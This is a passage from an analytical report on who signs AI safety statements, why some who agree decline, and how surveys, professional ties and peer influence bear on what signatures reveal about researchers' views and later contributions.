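Company leaders were less consistent. Of five senior figures who signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023 (Altman, Hassabis, Scott and the two Amodeis), only Dario Amodei was on the first-day list in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who also signed the 2023 statement, was not among the prominent names that day but had signed by 2 August, according to Willison. Five people are too few to generalize about executives, but the contrast with the Red Lines signatories suggests that a senior figure's support for a one-sentence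 warning does not reliably predict whether they will back a more specific request.

The Statement on Superintelligence initially listed ten people before the first break on its front page. Four of them, the scientists and technologists Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, had signed one or both of the 2023 statements. The other six came mainly from politics, the military and the media, and had not been leading names on either statement. They were Bannon, Beck, Rice, the businessman Richard Branson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former congressman Joe Crowley.

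A few people have signed statements for more than a decade. Luke Muehlhauser was an early signatory of the 2015 letter and an initial signatory of the Red Lines statement. By then he directed AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed both the Red Lines statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. A new signature from people like these adds almost no information beyond what their careers already show.

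### How far signatories represent the field

A survey that selects researchers without regard to their views gives a better idea of how common those views are than a list of signatories, which is drawn from people who agree. The most relevant survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations for the latest round in December 2024 to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

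The researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Their average estimate was 18% across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents. About half (51%) put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. On the general version of the question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

Concern therefore seems much more common in the field than signing. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation put the risk at 10% or more, about 760 of those invited, or 4%, did. The true share is probably much higher, because it is unlikely that every worried researcher replied.

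The survey is a better guide to researchers who publish, while the 2026 list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories is more useful for learning about employees at the leading laboratories. Neither covers the whole field. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thought its sample probably under-represented researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. The survey answers were also already 19 months old when *Pacing the Frontier* came out.

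Surveys also have biases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Wording matters at least as much for statements, which people can only sign or not sign.

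Interviews with laboratory insiders are even less representative. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Palisade acknowledged finding them through its own contacts and over-representing members of safety teams. Some interviewees also signed the statements. Nanda and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Phuong had also signed the Red Lines statement, as had Jeffrey Ladish, an interviewee who runs Palisade. A reader of all three sources could easily mistake a few active people for a much larger group.

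Signatories also do not necessarily want stronger action than their colleagues. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the tools to do so, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories did not want a pause, based on his conversations with many of them. Some researchers who have never signed a statement may therefore want more drastic measures than the average 2026 signatory.

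Future surveys could make this comparison much more precise by asking respondents which statements, if any, they had signed. Researchers could then compare signatories and non-signatories who have similar jobs and similar views of the risk, which published lists of names don't allow.

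## Why people sign, and why some who agree do not

The evidence on why people sign comes from interviews with signatories and from comments that some of them published. In the most detailed study, *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the first signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, and found that almost none had expected a pause.

### A study of early pause-letter signatories

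Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote the study for a course at MIT in spring 2023, and it did not go through peer review. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, then nearly all the remaining early signatories with a link to MIT, since people there were more likely to notice a message from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They spoke to 21 people, and others answered through one of two online forms.

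The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. Most were probably early invited signatories, because the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the letter had over 50,000 signatures by that spring, though the count may have included unchecked names. This was two years before the Statement on Superintelligence, so the figure did not originate from confusing the two.

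Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any signatory had expected one. A large majority of respondents also did not believe in the letter's catastrophic scenario.

Some signatories disagreed with much more than that. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Others liked the idea of a pause, including Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, who thought it wise to give everyone a chance to breathe. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that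 on average the letter matched his views.

The sample is small and self-selected, and it over-represents MIT. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after the letter came out, when no pause had followed, so some respondents may have remembered being more sceptical than they were when they signed. Respondents read and approved how the paper represented them, which guarded against misquotation but also gave them a chance to soften what they had said. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories rejected the letter's main demand, but it does show that well-informed people sometimes sign a text while rejecting most of it.

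### What they hoped to achieve

Struckman and Kupiec sorted the reasons for signing into four groups.

**Slowing down.** Every respondent thought AI development was moving too fast. Rosman said that software developers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it, but with very powerful AI there might be only one chance to get it right.

**Giving companies an excuse to slow down.** Some signatories sympathised with the companies, which risked falling behind if they slowed down alone. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop. A public letter could give a cautious company an excuse to slow down. Reiner believed the letter had already slowed some companies, though he admitted that nobody could know. Perilli doubted that people with a chance to build human-level AI would let a group of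 researchers get in their way.

**Alerting regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, was less hopeful because he thought governments generally don't understand technology.

Some people signed to alert the public. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Vardi mostly disagreed with the text but signed because he valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

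All four motives depend on other people acting. On one of the forms, signatories were asked for their "proposed next steps following this letter", which was the closest the study came to asking about their plans. The proposals in the paper are mainly for governments, companies and universities, such as regulating AI, restricting public access to the largest models and requiring engineers to study philosophy. Very little in them is about what the signatories would do themselves.

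The signatories' worries also affect what should count as a later contribution. Most were more concerned about problems such as misinformation, fraud, job losses and concentrated power than about extinction. James Koppel, a software specialist, was an exception, arguing that even a 1% chance of extinction would be too high. Someone worried about fraud might go on to work on consumer protection, and a study that counted only work on catastrophic risk would miss that contribution.

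### Reasons given in 2026

Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could publish a comment beside their name, and 70 of the 1,134 people on the first-day list (6%) did. These comments are more public than the 2023 interviews, and people may have written them partly with colleagues and managers in mind.

About 20 of the *Pacing the Frontier* comments mention a race or competitive pressure, and about 15 say the world should have the option to slow down later. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already had to sprint every few months and would eventually hit problems that needed more time. Commenters also cite the public's need for protection from cyberattacks, fear of an arms race with China, and a wish for binding regulation.

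Three signatories said they valued the statement as a way to show how many people agreed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the laboratories all see that the others also want to slow down. This is called common knowledge, meaning that everyone holds a view and knows that the others hold it too. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon, and thought that demonstrating broad agreement was a valuable step. John Schulman of Thinking Machines also mentioned common knowledge, and wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

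The organisers of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk also wanted to "create common knowledge", as Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction* reported. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*.

Several people signed *Pacing the Frontier* with reservations:

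- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that attempts to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a sudden one during a crisis.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted, because he distrusted how governments might use such powerful technology.
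- Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

Most of the reservations about the 2026 statement concern how governments might use the tools, and hardly anyone who commented objected to developing them. The Decoder concluded from such comments that signing did not mean agreement, but that goes too far for this statement. The disagreement seems milder than Vardi's in 2023, probably because the 2026 text asked for less.

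Nobody says in the 70 comments what they will do next, but several people describe work they had already done. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, Dawn Song of Meta cited her work on testing whether AI agents can exploit software flaws, and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked to an essay he had published in March. The comments are therefore better evidence of past involvement than of plans. People had no particular reason to mention their plans in a comment supporting a request to the government, so we shouldn't conclude that they had none.

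### People who agree but do not sign

Sam Altman was not on the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*. The next day, he told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the text. Whatever his reason for not signing that day, his absence from the list did not mean he disagreed with the statement.

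Less famous people rarely explain publicly why they haven't signed. The most useful evidence comes from a 2025 debate among AI safety researchers. Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argued that people who join AI laboratories to make the technology safer should say publicly if they would prefer a ban to the current race. In a follow-up, the organisers of a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence discussed why some researchers who agreed with it had declined to sign. The organisers had circulated the text privately, mostly to people outside the leading laboratories.

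The table gives the main reasons and the organisers' replies. The last column is an inference about what each reason might mean for a person's later contribution.

| Reason for declining | Organisers' reply | Possible meaning for later contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is imprecise, or differs from how I would put it | A text for the public has to be short, and signatories can publish their caveats elsewhere | Little either way |
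| Policy is a different matter from stating technical facts | Policymakers need clear signals from experts | Research is more likely than testimony or campaigning |
| I don't want to expose myself | Agree to sign once enough colleagues have done so | Quiet work is more likely than public work |
| Safety researchers should save their political capital, perhaps until a catastrophe | A good response to a crisis depends on what people understood beforehand | The person may plan to act later |
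| I already speak publicly | A signature adds to the effect for little effort | The person is probably active already |

The organisers wanted signatures and described these reasons to answer them. They did not report how many people gave each one. Some people may also have given a polite reason instead of the real one, because it is easier to tell an organiser that a word is ambiguous than to admit fearing for one's job.

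Some people who declined to sign did not fully agree with the statement. Some thought the ban lacked a clear way to end it, or that governments would never cooperate on giving up such a valuable technology. The organisers accepted that people had a good reason not to sign if the statement did not accurately capture their views, even if they strongly agreed with its core.

One commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* wrote that a ban might be nice in theory but was not remotely tractable politically. Another commenter, who had signed the pause letter and several later texts, had come to think it was somewhat premature. They worried that early calls for a pause could seem like crying wolf and use up political will that would be more useful later, when there was better evidence of danger. Someone who signs often can therefore decline a particular text because of its timing.

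Fear of exposure is easier for organisers to address. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, invited company employees who feared a backlash to tell him privately that they would sign the Statement on Superintelligence if a certain number of colleagues did too. If ten people at a company would each sign only if the other nine did, then without such an arrangement none would sign, and an outsider would see no support there.

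### Who should help write the text

The organisers who supported a ban treated the refusals mainly as objections to overcome. One critic replied that they should first have asked the main researchers what sort of text they would sign, and then drafted one that was sure to have some support. Another person compared this approach to the way scientific bodies revise a position statement until nobody has a major objection.

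The first critic recalled that the Center for AI Safety had worked this way on its 2023 statement. One of the organisers agreed that the strategy was good, though difficult, and thought that the Statement on Superintelligence also had some major signatories before it circulated more widely. Changing a text later is hard because everyone who has already signed has to approve the new version.

The critic's advice would probably have persuaded people who objected only to the wording to sign, but it would have done less to persuade those who feared exposure or wanted to wait. Each compromise may also disappoint some people while attracting others.

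People objected to the Statement on Superintelligence from opposite sides. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that Dean Ball called it counterproductive and silly, and argued that any concrete version of the policy would not feel nice to sign. One signatory had hesitated because the text seemed to allow superhuman AI once there was some scientific consensus and public support. The statement's website let signatories add 600 characters of explanation, which made it easier for people with either kind of objection to sign.

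*Pacing the Frontier* also disappointed people who wanted a stronger statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. He would have asked for an option to "stop" before automated research got out of control. thezvi shared some of his regret but thought far fewer people would have signed if the statement had included that word.

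Other critics accept one of a statement's claims but reject the reasoning around it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed with the pause letter that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race. But Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that she thought the people behind the letter misunderstood how language models work. She could do a great deal to reduce the harms of AI without ever wanting to sign such a letter.

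### Signals and commitments

A signature can be a signal or a commitment. People signal to show others what they believe, or how many people share the belief. They commit when they promise to do something, such as spending a day a month on safety research.

Most AI safety statements since 2015 are signals, in that they call for action by laboratories, governments or society at large and don't commit most signatories to anything. The Asilomar principles come closer to a commitment for people who build AI, because they set standards for the signatories' own work. The pause letter also came closer to a commitment for the few signatories who could have stopped a large training run.

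A signature meant as a signal can be sincere and still be weak evidence of what the signer plans to do. Vardi and Koppel both wanted to draw attention to AI, and their signatures did that as soon as people saw them. A commitment is better evidence because people who don't intend to keep it are less likely to make it. Making a commitment might also change the signer's behaviour, an effect that experiments in other fields have tested.

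Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people agree with a statement and 100 of them will later make an active contribution. How well a signature predicts contribution depends on who signs:

| Kind of statement | Future contributors who sign (of 100) | Others who sign (of 900) | Signatories who later contribute | Non-signatories who later contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 30 | 9 | 77% | 7% |
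| Signal | 30 | 90 | 25% | 8% |
| Signal that many active people decline | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

In the first two cases, signatories are more likely than non-signatories to contribute, but a commitment predicts contribution much better than a signature does. In the third case, signing does not predict contribution, because future contributors are no more likely to sign than anyone else. This could happen if many of them already speak publicly or are saving their political capital.

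The third case is probably too pessimistic for the whole field, given how many established safety researchers have signed at least one statement. But some active people do decline, and each one who does makes signatures a poorer guide. Even in the first case, 70 of the 100 future contributors are missing from the list, so a funder or campaign that looked for contributors only among the signatories would miss most of them. It would do better to look at research papers, testimony and job histories as well.

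## Whether professional ties explain who signs

Many signers of AI safety statements knew each other long before they signed. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg all signed the 2015 letter. Several years earlier, Yudkowsky had introduced Hassabis and Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Thiel was also the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded.

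Professional ties are links people had before the statement through an employer, co-authorship, funding, training or shared organisations. These ties may make people more likely to sign and also help them find work in AI safety. If so, signatories could contribute more than other people even if signing is not evidence of commitment.

### Three ways ties can lead to signatures

Organisers invite people they know, who often know each other too, so the first names on a list are likely to include many colleagues and co-authors. Being asked seems to matter a great deal in other kinds of activism. *How Protesting Depends on Peers* (Biggs, 2016) cites an American study in which people who had been asked to protest had eleven times the odds of doing so. Biggs cautions that recruiters target people they expect to agree, so the request itself probably accounts for only part of that difference.

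People might also sign because a co-author persuaded them, or because a manager they respect had signed and that made it feel safe.

Like-minded people often already work together. Two researchers who worry about AI may join the same team because of that worry, then sign the same statement without discussing it. Sociologists call this tendency of similar people to form ties homophily.

Suppose two co-authors, Ana and Ben, both sign a statement. If Ana persuaded Ben, neither would have signed had the statement never reached her. If they were merely like-minded, Ben would have signed anyway. If both signed because an organiser knew them, a different organiser might have got neither signature.

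### Why a list cannot separate them

When two coauthors sign a statement, the signature list and their publications don't show why they both signed. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that this is a general problem. If people form ties partly because of unmeasured traits that also affect what they do, observational data cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions.

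Ana's signature is a clue to her opinions. Because people tend to work with others like them, her opinions are a clue to Ben's, which affect whether he signs. Ana's signature therefore helps to predict Ben's even if she doesn't influence him.

Signing can cluster strongly among co-authors because very worried researchers tend to work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of researchers are very worried about AI, and that half of them sign a statement, compared with 1% of other researchers. Suppose also that 60% of a very worried researcher's co-authors are very worried, compared with about 4% of other researchers' co-authors. Even if nobody persuaded anyone to sign, a signatory's co-author would have a 26% chance of signing, compared with 5% for a non-signatory's co-author.

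The gap between those two figures would disappear if we compared researchers who were equally worried beforehand, because very worried researchers sign half the time whatever their co-authors do. Without a measure of prior worry, a reader could easily conclude that signing spreads from colleague to colleague.

Knowing the order in which people signed would not solve the problem. Ana may have signed on Monday and Ben on Tuesday because Ana checks her email more often. One-sided ties don't solve it either. When a student considers a professor an important colleague but the professor doesn't think the same of the student, the professor's behaviour might predict the student's better than the reverse. This difference has been proposed as a sign of influence, but Shalizi and Thomas found the same pattern in a simulated network where nobody influenced anyone.

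They also showed that the opposite error is possible. When a behaviour spreads through a network of similar people, a trait with no effect on it can appear to be a cause. If signing spread by persuasion within a few teams that happened to hire from one university, having attended that university would predict signing even if it had no effect on anyone's views.

Colleagues also share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate source of confounding. Two engineers who saw the same model misbehave in a test might both sign that week, even if they had little in common before and never discussed it.

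The remedy is to measure either whatever leads people to form ties or whatever leads them to act, but this is hard to do completely. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of instant-messaging users that matched people on 46 characteristics and could still have missed an important one. Later work tries to infer the missing information from the network itself. A 2023 paper by Shalizi and Edward McFowland, included in Shalizi's reading list *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, estimates people's hidden positions in a network to isolate the influence of their peers. Such methods might work on co-authorship data, but they depend on the network reflecting the traits that matter, and two people could have nearly identical co-authors but very different opinions about AI risk.

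### Freedom Summer

The best-known study of ties and activism concerns a much riskier decision than signing a statement. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited mostly white Northern students to spend the summer in Mississippi helping Black residents register to vote. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used the application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but dropped out.

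Those who took part in Freedom Summer belonged to more organisations than the no-shows, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. The two groups differed much less in strength of belief. McAdam wrote in his 1988 book *Freedom Summer*, in a passage that Milan quotes in *Activism and social linkages*, that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows. The volunteers' ties left them better placed to act on their commitment.

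McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the applications in 1993. Biggs reports that they used about 800 of them and found that students were more likely to go if they belonged to an organisation and described themselves in a way that fitted it, as when a church member explained their motives in Christian terms. Membership alone may therefore matter less than whether it is part of how a person sees themselves.

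These studies cannot explain why people applied, because everyone in them had already volunteered and three-quarters of the applicants were already involved in the civil rights movement. Signing an AI statement is more like applying than like going to Mississippi, because it expresses support and requires little of the signatory. The results are therefore more useful for predicting which signatories will later contribute than for predicting who will sign. They suggest looking at a signatory's colleagues, organisations and previous work, since even strong opinions may not lead to action.

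Hidden traits remain a problem because the forms did not record everything that might matter. Students with many ties to other participants may have been braver or freer to travel. Biggs points out that the forms left out academic achievement and parents' social class, both of which other research had linked to student protest.

*Social networks and social movements* (Fernandez and McAdam, 1988) compared applicants from the University of Wisconsin at Madison and the University of California at Berkeley. A student's position in the network of campus organisations predicted participation at Wisconsin, after allowing for individual background, but not at Berkeley. Activism may have been so common at Berkeley that students did not need particular connections to get involved. Similarly, at an AI company where everyone hears about a statement within hours, having a friend among the organisers may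 have little effect on whether someone signs.

Dirk Oegema and Bert Klandermans (1994) followed sympathisers of the Dutch peace movement during a petition campaign, so their study is closer to the case of signatures. They looked at people who stopped supporting the campaign and people who supported it but never acted. According to a summary on the reading list for University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 924*, people with the most connections were the least likely to drop out. Ties may therefore help keep supporters as well as recruit them.

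### A study that separated influence from similarity

Biggs had unusually good data on what people intended to do before they met the peers who might influence them. A national survey asked American students entering college in 1967 how likely they were to protest. Researchers surveyed some of the same students again about two years later, by which time almost half had protested. Biggs analysed 11,355 students at 171 colleges.

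He measured peer influence by the share of a student's fellow freshmen who had thought they might protest. He controlled for more than 30 characteristics of the students, colleges and states, including each student's own estimate of whether they would protest. With these controls, a student's odds of protesting were almost twice as high at a college at the 90th percentile for potential protesters as at one at the 10th. Doubling the odds would raise an even chance of protesting to about two-thirds.

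Two further checks support peer influence as the explanation. The pattern also held among students who had expected not to protest, and who had presumably not chosen a college for its activism. It disappeared among students who changed college and so spent less time with those peers. But most of the variation between colleges came from differences in the students they admitted, and peer influence widened those differences.

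This study is probably the most useful model for research on AI statements, although joining a protest differs from filling in a form. It suggests that like-mindedness could explain most of the difference in signing between two teams while persuasion still affects many individuals. A similar study would ask researchers about their views and their willingness to sign before a statement circulated, then check who signed. A survey taken after publication would be much weaker, because signatories might describe their earlier opinions in a way that justified signing.

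Even a well-designed study may find little influence. Biggs describes research at the University of Wisconsin that used the random assignment of roommates. Students whose roommates discussed politics joined more organisations, but researchers detected no effect on protest or other political participation. The students were also unaware of their roommates' influence. Interviews with signatories might likewise miss persuasion that people don't notice.

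### How connected AI safety researchers are

A group of social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship in AI safety by assembling 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected component, meaning a chain of co-authors linked any two of them.

Even a loosely connected field can have one large component, so a large component does not by itself show that a community is very close. If 3,000 pairs of co-authors were scattered at random among 2,000 researchers, about 94% of the researchers would be in one component. Two people at opposite ends of it could be strangers, connected only by a long chain of co-authors.

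The students measured how much each author connected the network by calculating betweenness centrality, which is how often an author lies on the shortest paths between others. Authors with several affiliations across the papers made up less than 10% of the total but over 60% of the top quarter on this measure. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career, for example from a university to a company.

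People with ties to more than one organization can pass a draft statement between groups that otherwise rarely meet. Victoria Krakovna, for example, has ties to both the Future of Life Institute and Google DeepMind. The students did not examine whether people like her bring in more signatures.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution, but they collaborated less widely than the leading universities. Their employees may therefore be more likely to hear about a statement from a colleague than from an outside co-author. Employee statements in particular could spread through ties that do not appear in publications.

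The students chose the papers by hand from landmark works and recommended reading lists, so the network represents what active researchers consider important. One reader estimated that adding the papers listed by training programmes and similar organisations would bring the total to between 400 and 500. A participant in a training programme may work with a mentor from a company but list their university on the paper, which would make universities look more central than they are.

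Co-authorship also doesn't capture ties formed through money and ideas. Campos and Schiff trace the field's early organisations to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of radically enhanced humans, and to the "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, grew more influential from the early 2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote many of the early articles on AI risk, and researchers still use concepts they promoted.

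The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money created a pipeline into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two graduates of the same programme might therefore have strong professional ties even if they never wrote a paper together.

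### Testing whether signatories are unusually connected

Researchers could combine a list of signatories with a co-authorship network. Consider a field of 2,000 researchers with 3,000 pairs of co-authors, in which 100 researchers sign a statement. If the signatories were a random sample, the expected number of co-author pairs in which both people signed would be

3,000 × (100 ÷ 2,000) × (99 ÷ 1,999) ≈ 7.4.

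Suppose the actual number is 60, about eight times as many. Random samples would rarely produce more than 15 or 20, so chance would be an implausible explanation. The result would show that the signatories were much more connected to each other than randomly chosen researchers are.

If there were 60 pairs of coauthors among the signers, nearly all of them could come from a single paper, because 11 coauthors who all signed would form 55 pairs (11 × 10 ÷ 2). The 60 pairs would therefore not show 60 separate cases of one colleague influencing another. The doctoral students reduced this problem by giving each pair on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 1), so the 55 pairs would count for about 17. A researcher using weights would also have to recalculate the number expected by chance.

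The expected number also depends on whom we compare the signatories with. Organisers tend to invite prominent people, who usually have more co-authors, and a statement about AI safety will mainly attract people who already work on the subject.

| Assumption about the 100 signatories | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| A random sample of all 2,000 researchers | 7.4 |
| Twice as many co-authors as the average researcher, but otherwise random | About 30 |
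| A random sample of 400 safety researchers, who have 1,000 co-author pairs among themselves | About 62 |

Under the last assumption, 60 pairs would be unsurprising. The signatories would be closely connected because safety researchers in general are, and knowing who had worked with whom would not help predict which researchers signed.

Even if pairs of co-authors both signed much more often than the right baseline predicts, that would not show why. Invitations, persuasion and shared views would all produce more such pairs. The test is still worth doing, because a result close to the baseline would be evidence that co-authorship has little to do with signing.

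### Early invited signatories and later ones

Professional ties probably matter in different ways before and after a statement is published. Someone has to show the text to early invited signatories, while later ones may hear about it from a colleague, the news or social media.

A researcher could therefore split the 60 pairs by when each person signed. Suppose 50 of the 100 signatories were invited and signed early, and the other 50 signed later. The table shows what chance predicts and two ways the 60 pairs might divide.

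| Type of co-author pair | Expected by chance | Ties mainly among invited people | Ties mainly between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invited early | 1.8 | 50 | 20 |
| One invited early, one signed later | 3.8 | 8 | 32 |
| Both signed later | 1.8 | 2 | 8 |

If most co-author pairs were among the people invited to sign, the organisers' choices would be a likely explanation. If many later signatories had a co-author on the first list, persuasion would be more plausible, though they could also have signed independently because they shared their co-authors' views.

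Invitation records would allow a better test. A researcher could check whether invited people with more co-authors on the list were more likely to accept. Because everyone compared had been invited, the organisers' choice of whom to invite could not explain any difference.

Studies of later contributions should also compare early invited signatories with people of similar standing whom the organisers might have invited, rather than with people who found the form online.

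A funder can influence future signatories without having any professional tie to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects that make online content about AI safety and that, according to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Someone who sees this content and then signs a statement has been influenced by the donor's money but does not belong to the donor's network in any useful sense.

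### Pressure at work

Employees may also sign because they fear what colleagues or managers will think if they don't. OpenAI staff may have faced this pressure in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. That letter differed from an ordinary AI safety statement because it was about who should run the company.

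About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed, or 91%, so colleagues could easily have noticed the 70 or so who didn't. Employees also had reasons to sign that had little to do with their opinion of the board. Many had a financial interest in the company's survival, and anyone who expected Altman to return might have preferred to be on his side. Many employees surely supported Altman, and none of this shows that colleagues pressured any particular person, but a signature on such a letter is weak evidence of personal conviction.

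Even then, signing may have varied between teams. An online commenter looked up the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on explaining how language models work internally, and found that five had signed. Another had already left the company, so five of the remaining nine signed. If each employee had independently had a 91% chance of signing, five or fewer of a given nine would sign less than 1% of the time. The commenter may have chosen the paper because of who was missing, so this is only a hint that colleagues can resemble each other in refusing to sign as well as in signing.

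By contrast, only a small minority of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Pressure from above seems most plausible at Anthropic, because many of its leaders signed. But even there, about nine-tenths of the staff had not signed by the first evening, so strong company-wide pressure is unlikely. Pressure within a few teams whose managers had signed would be much harder to detect.

Pressure can also discourage people from signing, as the fears of retaliation in the Right to Warn letter suggest. People who sign despite such risks are probably more committed than people who sign to fit in. A study that treated all employee letters alike would mix these two groups.

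### Whether statements reflect one funded network

Critics see the close ties among AI safety advocates as a reason to discount what they say. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture" and hold the rationalist community partly responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of the technology. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The company's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's largest donors.

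Applied to statements, the charge is that hundreds of signatures may represent far fewer independent opinions. Statisticians use a similar idea when they survey people in groups. If *n* people belong to groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike people in the same group are (from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical), then

effective number of independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

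If 100 signatories come from ten teams of ten and ρ is 0.3, their signatures carry about as much information about opinion in the field as those of 27 unconnected people. They could carry even less, because the formula assumes that the teams are a random sample of the field, and invited signatories usually are not.

A grant to a signatory does not show that the donor bought the signatory's opinion. Donors look for people who already share their concerns, so the grant and the signature may both result from a belief the person held first. Comparing what people wrote before and after their first grant would help to show whether the money changed their views. Professional ties also do not show that the signatories are wrong, since those with relevant expertise may agree because they have seen the same good evidence.

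The number of countries represented in the AI safety community is a poor measure of its members' independence, because people on different continents may have come to the same views through effective altruism. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) credited effective altruism's local chapters around the world with giving the AI safety movement its international base. Defenders point to the range of people involved, and Frazier also argued that members came from many countries and professions, and that some of those working on AI could lose a great deal from strict regulation. This makes the community harder to dismiss as insular.

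The signatories' political variety is stronger evidence against professional ties as the explanation. Grants for AI safety research are unlikely to explain why Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck or Susan Rice signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute made a similar argument about a later declaration of policy priorities, almost certainly the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

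Both coalitions are good evidence that support for limits on AI extends beyond one funded network. They are weaker evidence that concern about extinction does too, because the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. The same institute also organised both texts, which gave it considerable influence over which prominent people saw them first.

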